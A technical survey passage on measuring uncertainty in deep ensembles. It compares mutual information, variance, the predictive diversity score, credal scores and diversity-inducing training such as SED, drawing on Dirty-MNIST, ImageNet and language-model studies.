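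The task itself was not hard. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured how close an input's features were to those of the training images, and this score reached an AUROC of 0.999 for the third network, a residual network with a constraint that keeps its internal features from collapsing together. The score reached only 0.714 and 0.890 for the other two networks, so its performance depends on the network's design.

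Half of the test digits are ambiguous, so the AUROC for the whole set is the mean of the AUROCs for the ambiguous and clean halves. If entropy had separated the clean digits from clothing perfectly, an overall AUROC of 0.84 would mean an AUROC of only 0.68 for the ambiguous digits. But the comparison had no control trained on clean digits alone, so it is unclear what share of the errors ambiguity caused.

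These detection figures are for single networks. An ensemble's averaged score could do better, because disagreement about the clothing would raise it. The ensemble results on Dirty-MNIST show the effect of more training data instead. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on 1%, 2% and 10% of the dataset, and the average mutual information on test images fell from 0.048 to 0.045 and then to 0.029. The average entropy of a single network trained on the same subsets was 0.74, 0.66 and 0.83. Ten times as much data thus reduced the ensemble's disagreement by 40% but did not reduce the single network's entropy, as the theory predicts for noise.

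The dataset's construction favours mutual information. To remove meaningless images, Mukhoti and colleagues filtered the artificial digits by the mutual information of the ensemble that had supplied the labels. They then discarded that ensemble and trained new networks, but the ambiguous images still in the dataset had been selected for low disagreement. Naturally ambiguous images have not been filtered this way, and ensemble members may well disagree about them more.

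### How closely scores follow human disagreement

Natural images have no known label frequencies, but several people can label the same image. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used the entropy of such labels as the ground truth for aleatoric uncertainty. They took the labels for ImageNet's validation images from ImageNet-ReaL, which has answers from multiple annotators for each image. They then calculated the rank correlation between this entropy and the uncertainty scores of 18 methods, including deep ensembles, all built on the same type of network.

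Almost all the methods had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. Uncertainty scores on ImageNet therefore tend to be higher where people disagree, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in rank. Because many images have exactly the same human entropy, the highest achievable correlation is below 1, though nobody knows by how much.

The result is only indirect evidence about the averaged score, because Mucsányi and colleagues reported, for each method, whichever of up to fourteen ways of computing a score did best. For deep ensembles, that may not have been the entropy or confidence of the average. Some of the correlation may also reflect real ignorance, since ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a network has less experience with them. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty from one alternative decomposition had correlations of up to 0.45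 with human disagreement, which suggests that disagreement between members has the same problem on natural images.

Only the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, had no correlation with human disagreement. It was also the best at detecting artificially degraded images, though it had the advantage of being tuned on degradations of the same strength. An uncertainty score can evidently ignore ambiguity, but the scores based on predicted probabilities in this benchmark reflected it.

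### Questions with several correct answers

The same problem arises with language models when a question has several correct answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack with the question of which drug to prescribe for type 2 diabetes. A well-informed model should concentrate its probability on the only correct answer to the first, insulin, and spread it over the several plausible drugs for the second.

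Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty using the formula at the start of this section. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and $p$ is the model's prediction, the entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part and $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ is the epistemic part. The KL term measures the model's actual error, whereas mutual information measures disagreement among the ensemble's members.

If only one answer is correct, the true entropy is zero and the epistemic part, or error, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. The error must then be large when the model's entropy is high. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.673 nats, neither answer has a probability above 0.6, so the error is at least $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$ nats either way. When entropy is low, the error may still be large because the model may be confidently wrong, but this is unlikely if the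 model's average loss is low. The theorems explain why entropy has done well on benchmarks whose questions have one answer each.

The guarantee disappears once several answers can be correct. Any prediction over $K$ answers could match the true frequencies exactly, giving an error of zero. It is also possible that only the answer with the lowest predicted probability is ever correct. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the error would be at least $\log K$. For example, a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) has zero error if the true frequencies are 60/40, but an error of 0.916 nats if the second answer is always correct. Any score computed from the prediction alone has the same value in both cases. This includes every score computed from an ensemble's averaged prediction, because the average is itself a single prediction.

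The proof shows only what is possible, and a trained model will seldom be wrong in the worst possible way, so a score could still be useful on average. Only experiments can show whether it is. Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions and estimated the answer distributions by counting how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63 nats. On the two sets, existing uncertainty estimates for language models did little better than chance. The counts only approximate the true distribution, so a model that had learned a different but reasonable one would appear to be in error.

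Mutual information is not guaranteed to indicate epistemic uncertainty under ambiguity either. If each member is certain of a different answer and all the answers are equally likely, mutual information is at its maximum even though the average is exactly right. Members that had memorised noisy labels and split three to two on a photograph whose true frequencies were 60/40 would also disagree while their average was exactly right. The ensemble would then have no epistemic uncertainty by Tomov and colleagues' definition, although none of its members had learned the correct probabilities.

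## Scores that compare the members directly

Averaging discards the differences between members, so researchers have proposed several scores computed from the members' separate predictions. These scores do not all measure the same thing. Four inputs from the previous sections can serve as test cases. On input 1 all five members output (0.6, 0.4), and on input 3 they all output (0.5, 0.5). On input 2 three members assign probability 1 to "cat" and two assign probability 1 to "dog". On input 4, the strange animal, four members output (0.95, 0.05) and the fifth outputs (0.05, 0.95). A measure of disagreement should be at its minimum on inputs 1 and 3 and higher on the other two.

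### Variance across members

The simplest measure is how much the probability of a class varies from member to member. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction, the variance of the answer to "is the label $c$?" splits in two, by the law of total variance:

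$$\underbrace{\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_c^m(1-p_c^m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_c^m-\bar p_c)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Summing over the classes gives one value for each component. On input 2, "cat" and "dog" each have a total of 0.24, all of it epistemic, so the epistemic score is 0.48. Input 1 also has a total of 0.48, but all of it is aleatoric.

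The values for single classes are also useful. Sale and colleagues show a tumour scan for which an ensemble has little aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot of both about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask its experts to label more scans of only those two diseases.

The same paper derives variance and mutual information from the same definitions. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss achievable without knowing the true class probabilities, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss when they are known, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Log loss gives entropy and mutual information, and squared error gives the variance terms. In detection tests with ensembles of five networks on four pairs of datasets, the two epistemic scores differed by at most 0.013 in AUROC.

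Variance works poorly when the probabilities are small. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) points out that the variance of a class probability cannot exceed $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$. A class with an average probability of 0.01 therefore has a variance below 0.01, however much the members disagree about it. If five members are each certain of a different class, the summed variance is 0.8. If each member instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, and no two members share a class, the summed variance falls to 0.008, even though mutual information stays at its limit of 1.61 nats. On a task with 1,000 classes, the summed variance can therefore be close to zero even when the members disagree, if their predictions are diffuse.

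### The predictive diversity score

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed the predictive diversity score (PDS) as their replacement for the averaged score. For each class it takes the highest probability that any member gives, and then it sums over the classes:

$$\mathrm{PDS}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\max_m p_c^m(x).$$

Their formula also divides by the number of classes, but the values they report have not been divided. One ensemble of five has a mean PDS of 3.98 on ImageNet's validation images, whereas dividing by the 1,000 classes would keep every value at or below 0.005. Dividing by a constant does not change how the score ranks inputs.

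PDS is always at least 1, because the highest probability for each class is at least as large as the first member's, and the first member's probabilities sum to 1. It equals 1 only when all the members give the same probabilities, however unsure they are, so inputs 1 and 3 both score 1. If each member puts all its probability on a single class, the highest probability is 1 for each class that some member predicts and 0 for the others, so PDS equals the number of distinct predicted classes, which is 2 on input 2.

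For two members, the larger of two numbers is their mean plus half their difference, so

$$\mathrm{PDS}(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|p_c^1(x)-p_c^2(x)\right|.$$

The second term is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two members give to any set of classes. For input 4, five members make only two different predictions, and repeating a prediction does not change a maximum, so the score is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

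| | Variance (epistemic part) | Mutual information | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: all five (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2: three (1, 0), two (0, 1) | 0.48 | 0.673 | 2 |
| Input 3: all five (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4: four (0.95, 0.05), one (0.05, 0.95) | 0.26 | 0.341 | 1.9 |

All three scores rank inputs 1 and 3 lowest, as they should. But PDS rates input 4 almost as high as input 2, while the other two scores rate it roughly half as high as input 2. They differ because PDS does not depend on how many members make each prediction. One member that confidently disagrees with the rest raises PDS as much in an ensemble of a hundred as in an ensemble of five. This is useful if that member has detected something the others missed, but a drawback if it is just badly trained. Adding a member can also never lower PDS, so values from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable.

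None of these scores is fully independent of ambiguity, either. Suppose the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits differs slightly between two members, by 0.4. If the photograph is ambiguous, the members might give "cat" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, for a PDS of 1.10. If it is clearly a cat, the same difference might produce probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94, for a PDS of 1.02. The excess over 1 is about five times as large on the ambiguous photograph. Mutual information is also about five times as large, and variance is 25 times as large. Random differences between training runs can therefore make ambiguous but familiar inputs look somewhat unfamiliar, even when the score never uses the average.

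### Conflict or ignorance

Mutual information is the usual choice among these scores and has received the most detailed criticism. Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and argued that mutual information lacks several of them.

One requirement is that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform belief about a coin's bias. But mutual information, as calculated earlier, is only 0.28 bits for that belief, compared with 1 bit for the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails.

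They also require epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief moves along the scale without changing width. In their example, a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 moves to between 0.45 and 0.85, and they report that mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. The integrals actually give 0.039 and 0.043, so the rise is much smaller than they reported. The effect is larger for a uniform belief between 0.6 and 1, which has the same width and a mutual information of 0.068 bits.

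Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Mutual information is the mean divergence of the individual hypotheses from their average, so it is highest when belief is split between two opposite certainties. It is lower when belief is uniform, because many hypotheses are then close to the average. For example, if five ensemble members give "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their predictions leave the probability very uncertain, but their mutual information is only 0.18 nats, about a quarter of the value for input 2.

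Alamri and colleagues reduce the criticism to three premises: more spread means more uncertainty, the uniform belief is the most uncertain, and shifting a belief does not change its uncertainty. They ask whether the last two are reasonable demands. The first two contradict each other if any added spread must raise the measure. Each bias that the uniform belief allows, say 0.7, can be replaced with a 70% chance of a two-headed coin and a 30% chance of a two-tailed one. This spreads the belief out without moving its mean, and produces the belief that the coin has two identical sides. A measure that always rises with spread must therefore rank that belief above the uniform one. Variance does so, with 0.50 against 0.17 when summed over both sides of the coin. Sale and colleagues, who include Wimmer, acknowledge that their variance measure of epistemic uncertainty is not maximal for the uniform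 belief, and they call the requirement of maximality controversial.

The derivation from losses also explains the ranking. Mutual information is the amount by which learning the true probabilities would reduce the expected log loss on the next prediction. Someone who learns which of the two trick coins they hold can predict every toss, which reduces the expected loss by a full bit. Someone who starts from the uniform belief and learns that the bias is 0.6 still can't predict the tosses well. Mutual information therefore measures how much ignorance of the true probabilities worsens the prediction, and is a poor measure of how many possibilities remain open. This arguably makes it the better quantity for a user who wants to know whether more data would improve the predictions. Heiss and colleagues consider a similar contrast, between members that sit in opposite corners and members that scatter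 everywhere, and suggest that a user should usually read either pattern as high epistemic uncertainty.

Toure and Stephens defend the sensitivity to shifts. They approximate mutual information by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{v_c}{\bar p_c},$$

where $v_c$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for class $c$. Dividing by the mean offsets the tendency of variance to vanish for unlikely classes. If one member puts the probability of a dangerous disease at 1% and another at 3%, they disagree more seriously than two members who say 50% and 52%, but a measure that is unaffected by shifts has to treat the two cases alike. The approximation is rough when disagreement is strong. On input 2 it gives 0.50 nats instead of 0.673.

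Toure and Stephens tested the terms for single classes on retinal photographs from a pool of 39,970. A network graded each photograph and referred the uncertain ones to a doctor, and the risk was the share of serious cases it missed among those it kept. Averaged over different referral rates, ranking photographs by uncertainty about the serious grades gave a risk 34.7% lower than ranking by mutual information and 56.2% lower than ranking by variance. Much of the gain over mutual information probably came from focusing on the serious grades, so it is not evidence against mutual information as an overall measure. The predictions came from 30 random draws of a single Bayesian network's weights. Toure and Stephens concluded that how the predictions were obtained mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

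When a belief spreads out around a fixed mean, mutual information must rise. The total entropy stays the same because the mean does, while the average entropy falls because entropy is concave. Sale and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their class-by-class version. Wimmer and colleagues mistakenly claimed that mutual information can fall in this case, and Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) repeat the claim in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. The original example compares a belief with a mean of 0.7 to one with a mean of 0.5, so it does not hold the mean fixed.

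### Credal scores

Some researchers use the members to define a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible, with no weights attached. They prefer not to treat the members as a sample from a belief. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and include every distribution that stays within these intervals. The upper ends of the intervals add up to PDS. Their score is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest.

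The intervals shrink to points on inputs 1 and 3, so the score is 0. On input 2 they run from 0 to 1, and the score is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. On input 4 they run from 0.05 to 0.95, and the score is 0.495 nats. As with PDS, a single outlying member can widen the set considerably, so some credal methods discard outliers.

Shifting all the members' probabilities by the same amount can change this score far more than it changes mutual information. If their probabilities for "cat" range from 0.45 to 0.55, the entropy gap is 0.005 nats, because entropy is nearly flat around one half. If they range from 0.05 to 0.15, the gap is 0.224 nats, about 45 times as large. With two members at the ends of each interval, mutual information differs by a factor of about three. The credal score is also slow to compute for many inputs, since each input requires two optimisations. In one timing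 test on CIFAR-10 images, computing the predictions took under two seconds, while computing the uncertainties took 116 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training. They object that disagreement between the members of an ordinary deep ensemble mostly reflects the randomness of training. In their method, CreDRO, each member learns only from a set share of the highest-loss examples in every batch. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of the batch. High-loss examples often come from groups that are rare in the training data, so each member is in effect trained for a different degree of change in the inputs.

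The experiment used ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, as the OOD inputs. The baseline, an ordinary ensemble scored with mutual information, had an AUROC of 0.906. Changing only the score to the credal one or changing only the training raised it to 0.916, and CreDRO, which combines both changes, reached 0.925. CreDRO also beat the baseline on the other four OOD datasets. But the baseline always used mutual information, so the results do not show whether a credal score beats a score computed from the averaged prediction alone.

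One concern with selecting the examples with the highest loss is that they may include mislabelled ones. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels, the AUROC of a five-member CreDRO ensemble on the same task fell from 0.914 to 0.836. An ordinary ensemble with a credal score did slightly worse with the same label noise, at 0.817. Selecting hard examples therefore still worked reasonably well, but noisy labels evidently make detection harder for scores based on disagreement too.

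### Gating and rescaling

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* proposes a score for deciding whether to trust a prediction. It uses only the two classes with the highest average probabilities, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the members' probabilities for them:

$$1 - \bar p_1\left(1 - e^{-r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\bar p_1 - \bar p_2}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The ratio $r$ compares the lead of the top class with the members' disagreement about it. If the lead is large relative to the disagreement, the bracket is close to 1 and the score is close to one minus the confidence of the averaged prediction. If the members disagree a lot, the bracket shrinks and the score rises towards 1.

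Inputs 1, 2 and 4 score 0.40, 0.90 and 0.62, so the strange animal correctly ranks above the blurred cat. Input 3, however, gets the maximum score of 1 because its top two classes are tied. The score is also high when the members disagree only slightly about a near-tie. If the average is (0.51, 0.49) and the standard deviations are 0.05, the score is 0.91, although mutual information is only about 0.005 nats. A high score can therefore mean either ignorance or a familiar input that is split almost evenly between two classes. This matters less for the score's intended purpose, since a person should perhaps check the prediction in either case, and the paper recommends the score as a complement to mutual information. With ensembles of five networks, its rank correlation with mutual information was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100. Its main advantage is speed, particularly over scores that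 compare every pair of members.

The paper also builds a similar gate into training. Each class has a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the members disagree about that class. The network multiplies every member's probability for the class by this weight, then renormalises. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a five-network ensemble from 83.6% to 87.5% and roughly halved its calibration error. It also roughly halved the variance between members, which leaves less disagreement to use as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

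JUCAL, the calibration method of Heiss and colleagues, takes the opposite route and repairs the average itself. Let $f_m$ be the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ their mean. The calibrated prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is the temperature of the members, and $c_2$ scales their disagreement. JUCAL tries many pairs and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on held-out data. Suppose the "cat" logits of five members exceed their "dog" logits by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.91. Setting $c_2$ to 3 lowers it to 0.70, while input 1 stays at 0.6. This brings the two inputs' confidences much closer together but does not reverse their order, which ordinary temperature scaling could not reverse either.

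Stretching has little effect when the members are already confident. On input 4, the same value of $c_2$ raises the confidence only from 0.77 to 0.80, because the four members in the majority give their class a higher probability, while the dissenting member's probability for that class is already near zero and can barely fall.

On six text classification tasks, JUCAL reduced by up to 20% the number of classes a user must list to include the right one with high reliability, typically 99%. Five models with JUCAL often outperformed 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. Heiss and colleagues also compared ensembles trained on 10% and 100% of the data. With 50 models, the epistemic component after calibration was lower with the full data on all six tasks, while the aleatoric component showed no systematic decrease, as the definitions of the two components require. These ensembles combined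 language models of different designs, so their members' predictions could differ for more reasons than those of a deep ensemble.

### Scores that need no ensemble

Epistemic uncertainty can also be estimated without measuring disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues use feature-space density, which needs only one trained network. They record the network's internal features for every training image and fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. A new input counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under the combined distributions, whatever class probabilities the network gives it, so an ambiguous photograph can still count as familiar. As the Dirty-MNIST results showed, the method depends on the network's design, because some networks map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features.

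Grünefeld and colleagues instead use a single network to estimate the variance across hypothetical members. Their epistemic score is the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights, which indicates how much small changes in the weights would alter the prediction. They assume that all the weights are equally uncertain and independent of one another. On small classification problems, the rank correlation between their scores and variances from a much slower sampling method ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They also used the estimates to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. A combination of the epistemic and aleatoric scores reached a mean AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but was close to chance on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

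## The ImageNet test of averaging against diversity

Rubinstein and colleagues published their objection to the averaged score with an experiment on ImageNet. They compared the confidence of the averaged prediction with PDS, the sum over classes of the highest probability that any member gives. The averaged score did far better on an ordinary ensemble, and PDS did better only after they trained the members to disagree.

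In the main comparison, every ensemble had five members built on the same DeiT-3B, an image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers froze all but the network's last two layers, which they trained separately for each member on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They built their baseline "deep ensemble" the same way and acknowledge that it is really a shallow one. Its members had different random seeds but received identical features for every image.

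The in-distribution inputs were ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Two of the OOD sets, iNaturalist (10,000 images) and OpenImages-O (17,000), contain only classes that ImageNet lacks, which is called semantic shift. The other OOD images came from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet images with artificial damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. The test used the mildest and most severe levels. These images keep ImageNet's classes and change only in appearance, which is called covariate shift.

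### Training members to disagree

The training method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), builds on an idea from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. Members should agree on the training data, where the labels are known, and disagree on OOD data, where they are not. Let $\hat y$ be the class that member $m$ predicts for an image. The disagreement loss for members $m$ and $l$ is

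$$d(p^m,p^l) = -\log\Big(p^m_{\hat y}\,(1-p^l_{\hat y}) + p^l_{\hat y}\,(1-p^m_{\hat y})\Big).$$

If we draw one label from each member's prediction, the bracket is the probability that exactly one of the two labels is $\hat y$. When both members give $\hat y$ a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues expected the averaged prediction to benefit from disagreement between members, since averaging confident predictions for different classes gives a flat distribution. But their method needs unlabelled out-of-distribution images. They also trained the members one after another, because training them together was unstable.

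SED trains the members together and needs no OOD images. It makes them disagree on hard training images instead. Let $\ell_n$ be the ensemble's cross-entropy loss on image $n$, and $\bar\ell$ the mean of this loss over the current batch. The image's weight is

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

Early in training, when the mean loss might be 5, an image with a loss of 10 has a weight of only 0.4. Later, when the mean has fallen to 0.5, an image with a loss of 5 has a weight of 20, and one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. The method therefore applies little pressure until the ensemble has learned enough for its errors to be informative, and then concentrates on the images it still gets wrong. The total loss for an image with label $y$ is

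$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m -\log p^m_{y} \;+\; \frac{\lambda\,\alpha_n}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<l} d(p^m,p^l),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the disagreement term. Training treats $\alpha_n$ as a constant, so the members cannot lower the total by manipulating the weights.

Comparing every pair of members is slow, because five members form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. SED therefore computes the disagreement term for only one random pair per batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53.

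### Detection with and without forced disagreement

The results below are AUROCs and include two other methods of forcing disagreement. A2D is the researchers' own version of the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, and DivDis is a related method with a different loss. Both trained models to disagree on unlabelled images from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

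| Training | Score | ImageNet-C, mild | ImageNet-C, severe | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Confidence of the average | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Plain ensemble | PDS | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Varied training settings | Confidence of the average | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Varied training settings | PDS | 0.643 | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.889 |
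| DivDis | Confidence of the average | 0.598 | 0.843 | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| DivDis | PDS | 0.600 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| A2D | Confidence of the average | 0.594 | 0.835 | 0.966 | 0.916 |
| A2D | PDS | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED | Confidence of the average | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| SED | PDS | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

For the plain ensemble, PDS was not much better than guessing on iNaturalist and OpenImages. The members hardly disagreed. Their mean PDS, which can range from 1 to 5, was 1.10 on both the validation images and iNaturalist. They predicted different classes slightly more often on iNaturalist, with 1.31 distinct classes per image against 1.05 on the validation images, but presumably gave each class so little probability that PDS barely changed.

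The averaged score did not depend on disagreement here either. A single network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.958 on iNaturalist and 0.909 on OpenImages, and averaging five members added at most 0.002. Each member was already less confident on the unfamiliar images.

The shared backbone probably explains part of the failure of PDS. Pagliardini and colleagues had criticised an earlier method for relying on a fixed pretrained encoder, because members cannot use features that the encoder has discarded. Five networks trained separately from first layer to last might disagree more on unfamiliar images, so 0.592 is a poor estimate of how well PDS would work on a true deep ensemble.

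The result changed when SED forced the ensemble members to disagree. The members of the ensemble used for semantic shift predicted 1.36 distinct classes per validation image and 4.68 per iNaturalist image. PDS beat the same method's averaged score on all four OOD sets, with an AUROC 0.017 higher on iNaturalist and 0.026 higher on OpenImages. However, the ensemble with varied training settings had the best averaged scores in the table, and PDS with SED beat those by only 0.008 and 0.018. The paper does not give the spread of these AUROCs over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

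### What the detection cost in accuracy

The plain ensemble classified 85.5% of the validation images correctly. The SED ensemble with the best PDS results on iNaturalist and OpenImages reached 82.9%, and the one with the best results on ImageNet-C reached 1.0%. In this last ensemble, all five members predicted different classes on every validation image. Its mean PDS was 3.98 on undamaged images and 4.46 on severely damaged ones. That difference was enough to detect damage, but the ensemble was useless as a classifier, so anyone using it for detection would need another model for the predictions.

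Rubinstein and colleagues chose these two ensembles separately, each for its detection results on the OOD sets in the table. A user who does not know in advance whether to expect damaged images or new classes could not make that choice. For the averaged score, Rubinstein and colleagues chose other SED ensembles, with accuracies of 85.1% and 77.5%. The SED comparison is therefore between the best result for each score, obtained from ensembles with different members.

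A2D and DivDis provide cleaner evidence for PDS. On iNaturalist and OpenImages, their ensembles were 85.2% accurate with either score, and PDS still beat the averaged score by 0.003 to 0.005 on iNaturalist and 0.017 to 0.023 on OpenImages. PDS could thus provide most of its benefit on new classes with almost no loss of accuracy, provided that unlabelled images from outside the training distribution were available.

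The paper is inconsistent about how much SED reduces accuracy. Several tables in its appendix pair the same AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.941 with an accuracy of 85.3%, which would mean that SED barely reduced it. The main text explicitly presents the drops to 82.9% and 1.0% as a trade-off for better detection. The appendix may combine the accuracy of one training run with the detection results of another. An SED ensemble chosen for accuracy reached 85.3% on the validation images and classified 48.7% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 46.3% for the plain ensemble. Disagreement can therefore help accuracy on shifted images, although *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* reports that encouraging it during training almost always makes an ensemble worse.

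### How far the gain depends on the set-up

When Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last layer instead of the last two, the AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.964 on iNaturalist and from 0.941 to 0.928 on OpenImages. They suggest that the members end up with similar weights because training one linear layer is a convex problem, which has no separate basins.

They also repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, training only its last layer. SED raised the AUROC on the four OOD sets by 0.008 to 0.016 over a plain ensemble. The paper's text gives a much larger gain on iNaturalist, from 0.865 to 0.973, but the table has 0.873, which is almost certainly correct and puts the gain in line with the other three.

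The results also depended on which images the members disagreed on. In one variant, they disagreed only on a fixed set of 18,002 training images to which a pretrained network had given a confidence below 0.2. This gave AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.911, almost the same as the plain ensemble's averaged score. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024) likewise found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the data they use, though replacing ImageNet-R with another set of difficult images made little difference to detection with A2D and DivDis.

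Increasing the ensemble from five members to 50 lowered SED's AUROC substantially, to 0.934 on iNaturalist and 0.878 on OpenImages. With 50 members there are 1,225 possible pairs, so each pair is drawn for the same batch far less often, but drawing ten members per batch instead of two recovered only part of the drop in AUROC.

### Disagreement on ambiguous photographs

Rubinstein and colleagues argued that noisy labels lower every member's confidence on familiar images. The ImageNet experiment did not test this, because it neither varied the amount of label noise nor checked whether the validation images with low averaged confidence were the ambiguous ones. PDS might have done better because it ignores ambiguity, or because SED had trained the members to produce a strong signal of another kind.

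There is also reason to doubt that PDS ignores ambiguity after this training. An image with an ambiguous label keeps a high loss however long training lasts, so SED gives it a high weight and pushes the members apart on it. Annotators called 60% of the blurred photographs from earlier "cat" and 40% "dog", so cross-entropy alone leads both members of a two-member ensemble to output 0.6 for "cat". If they output 0.9 and 0.3 instead, their mean cross-entropy rises from 0.673 to 0.925, but the disagreement loss falls from 0.734 to 0.416. This lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda\alpha_n$ exceeds about 1.6. In a batch with a mean loss of 0.5, such photographs have an average weight of 2.7, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough, and the researchers tried values of $\lambda$ up to 5.

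The averaged prediction is still 0.6 after the move, but PDS has risen from 1 to 1.6 and mutual information from 0 to 0.205 nats. More data of the same kind would not help on these photographs. SED can therefore turn label noise into disagreement, which raises both scores as if it were epistemic uncertainty.

The paper's examples support the same conclusion. Rubinstein and colleagues describe the images with the most disagreement as ambiguous. On ImageNet-R, the image with the highest PDS was a drawing labelled "cowboy hat" for which "comic book" was also a valid answer. In slides from February 2025, they say that models tend to disagree on images with several valid labels, images where one class is a subclass of another, and images that are easy to confuse. More training data might resolve some of the confusions, but two valid labels on one image are a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty.

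This did not ruin detection on ImageNet. The SED ensemble for semantic shift had a mean PDS of 1.54 on validation images and 4.06 on iNaturalist, so any ambiguous validation images with a high PDS were too few to matter much. Such images might matter a great deal on a dataset like Dirty-MNIST, where half of the familiar images are ambiguous. Rubinstein and colleagues write that further work must establish when PDS works better in practice than other scores.

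### The odd result for mutual information

If PDS works because of disagreement, mutual information should do well on the same ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues compared eight scores for SED, and mutual information did worst. The table below shows all of them except the disagreement loss, which PDS matched or beat on every set.

| Score | ImageNet-C, mild | ImageNet-C, severe | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
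|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | 0.686 | 0.896 | 0.977 | 0.941 |
| Confidence of the average | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
| Average member entropy | 0.580 | 0.825 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
| Mean confidence of the members | 0.673 | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| Average energy | 0.633 | 0.858 | 0.977 | 0.908 |
| Mutual information | 0.503 | 0.539 | 0.586 | 0.576 |

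The entropy of the averaged prediction and the average entropy of the members detected OOD images equally well, to within 0.001. The difference between these entropies is mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, so the result suggests that removing disagreement from the averaged score made no difference to detection. Taken at face value, the entropy of the average found unfamiliar images through doubt that the members shared, which is usually labelled aleatoric, and the mutual information was close to noise. Average energy, which depends on the overall size of each member's logits and not on disagreement, also matched PDS on iNaturalist.

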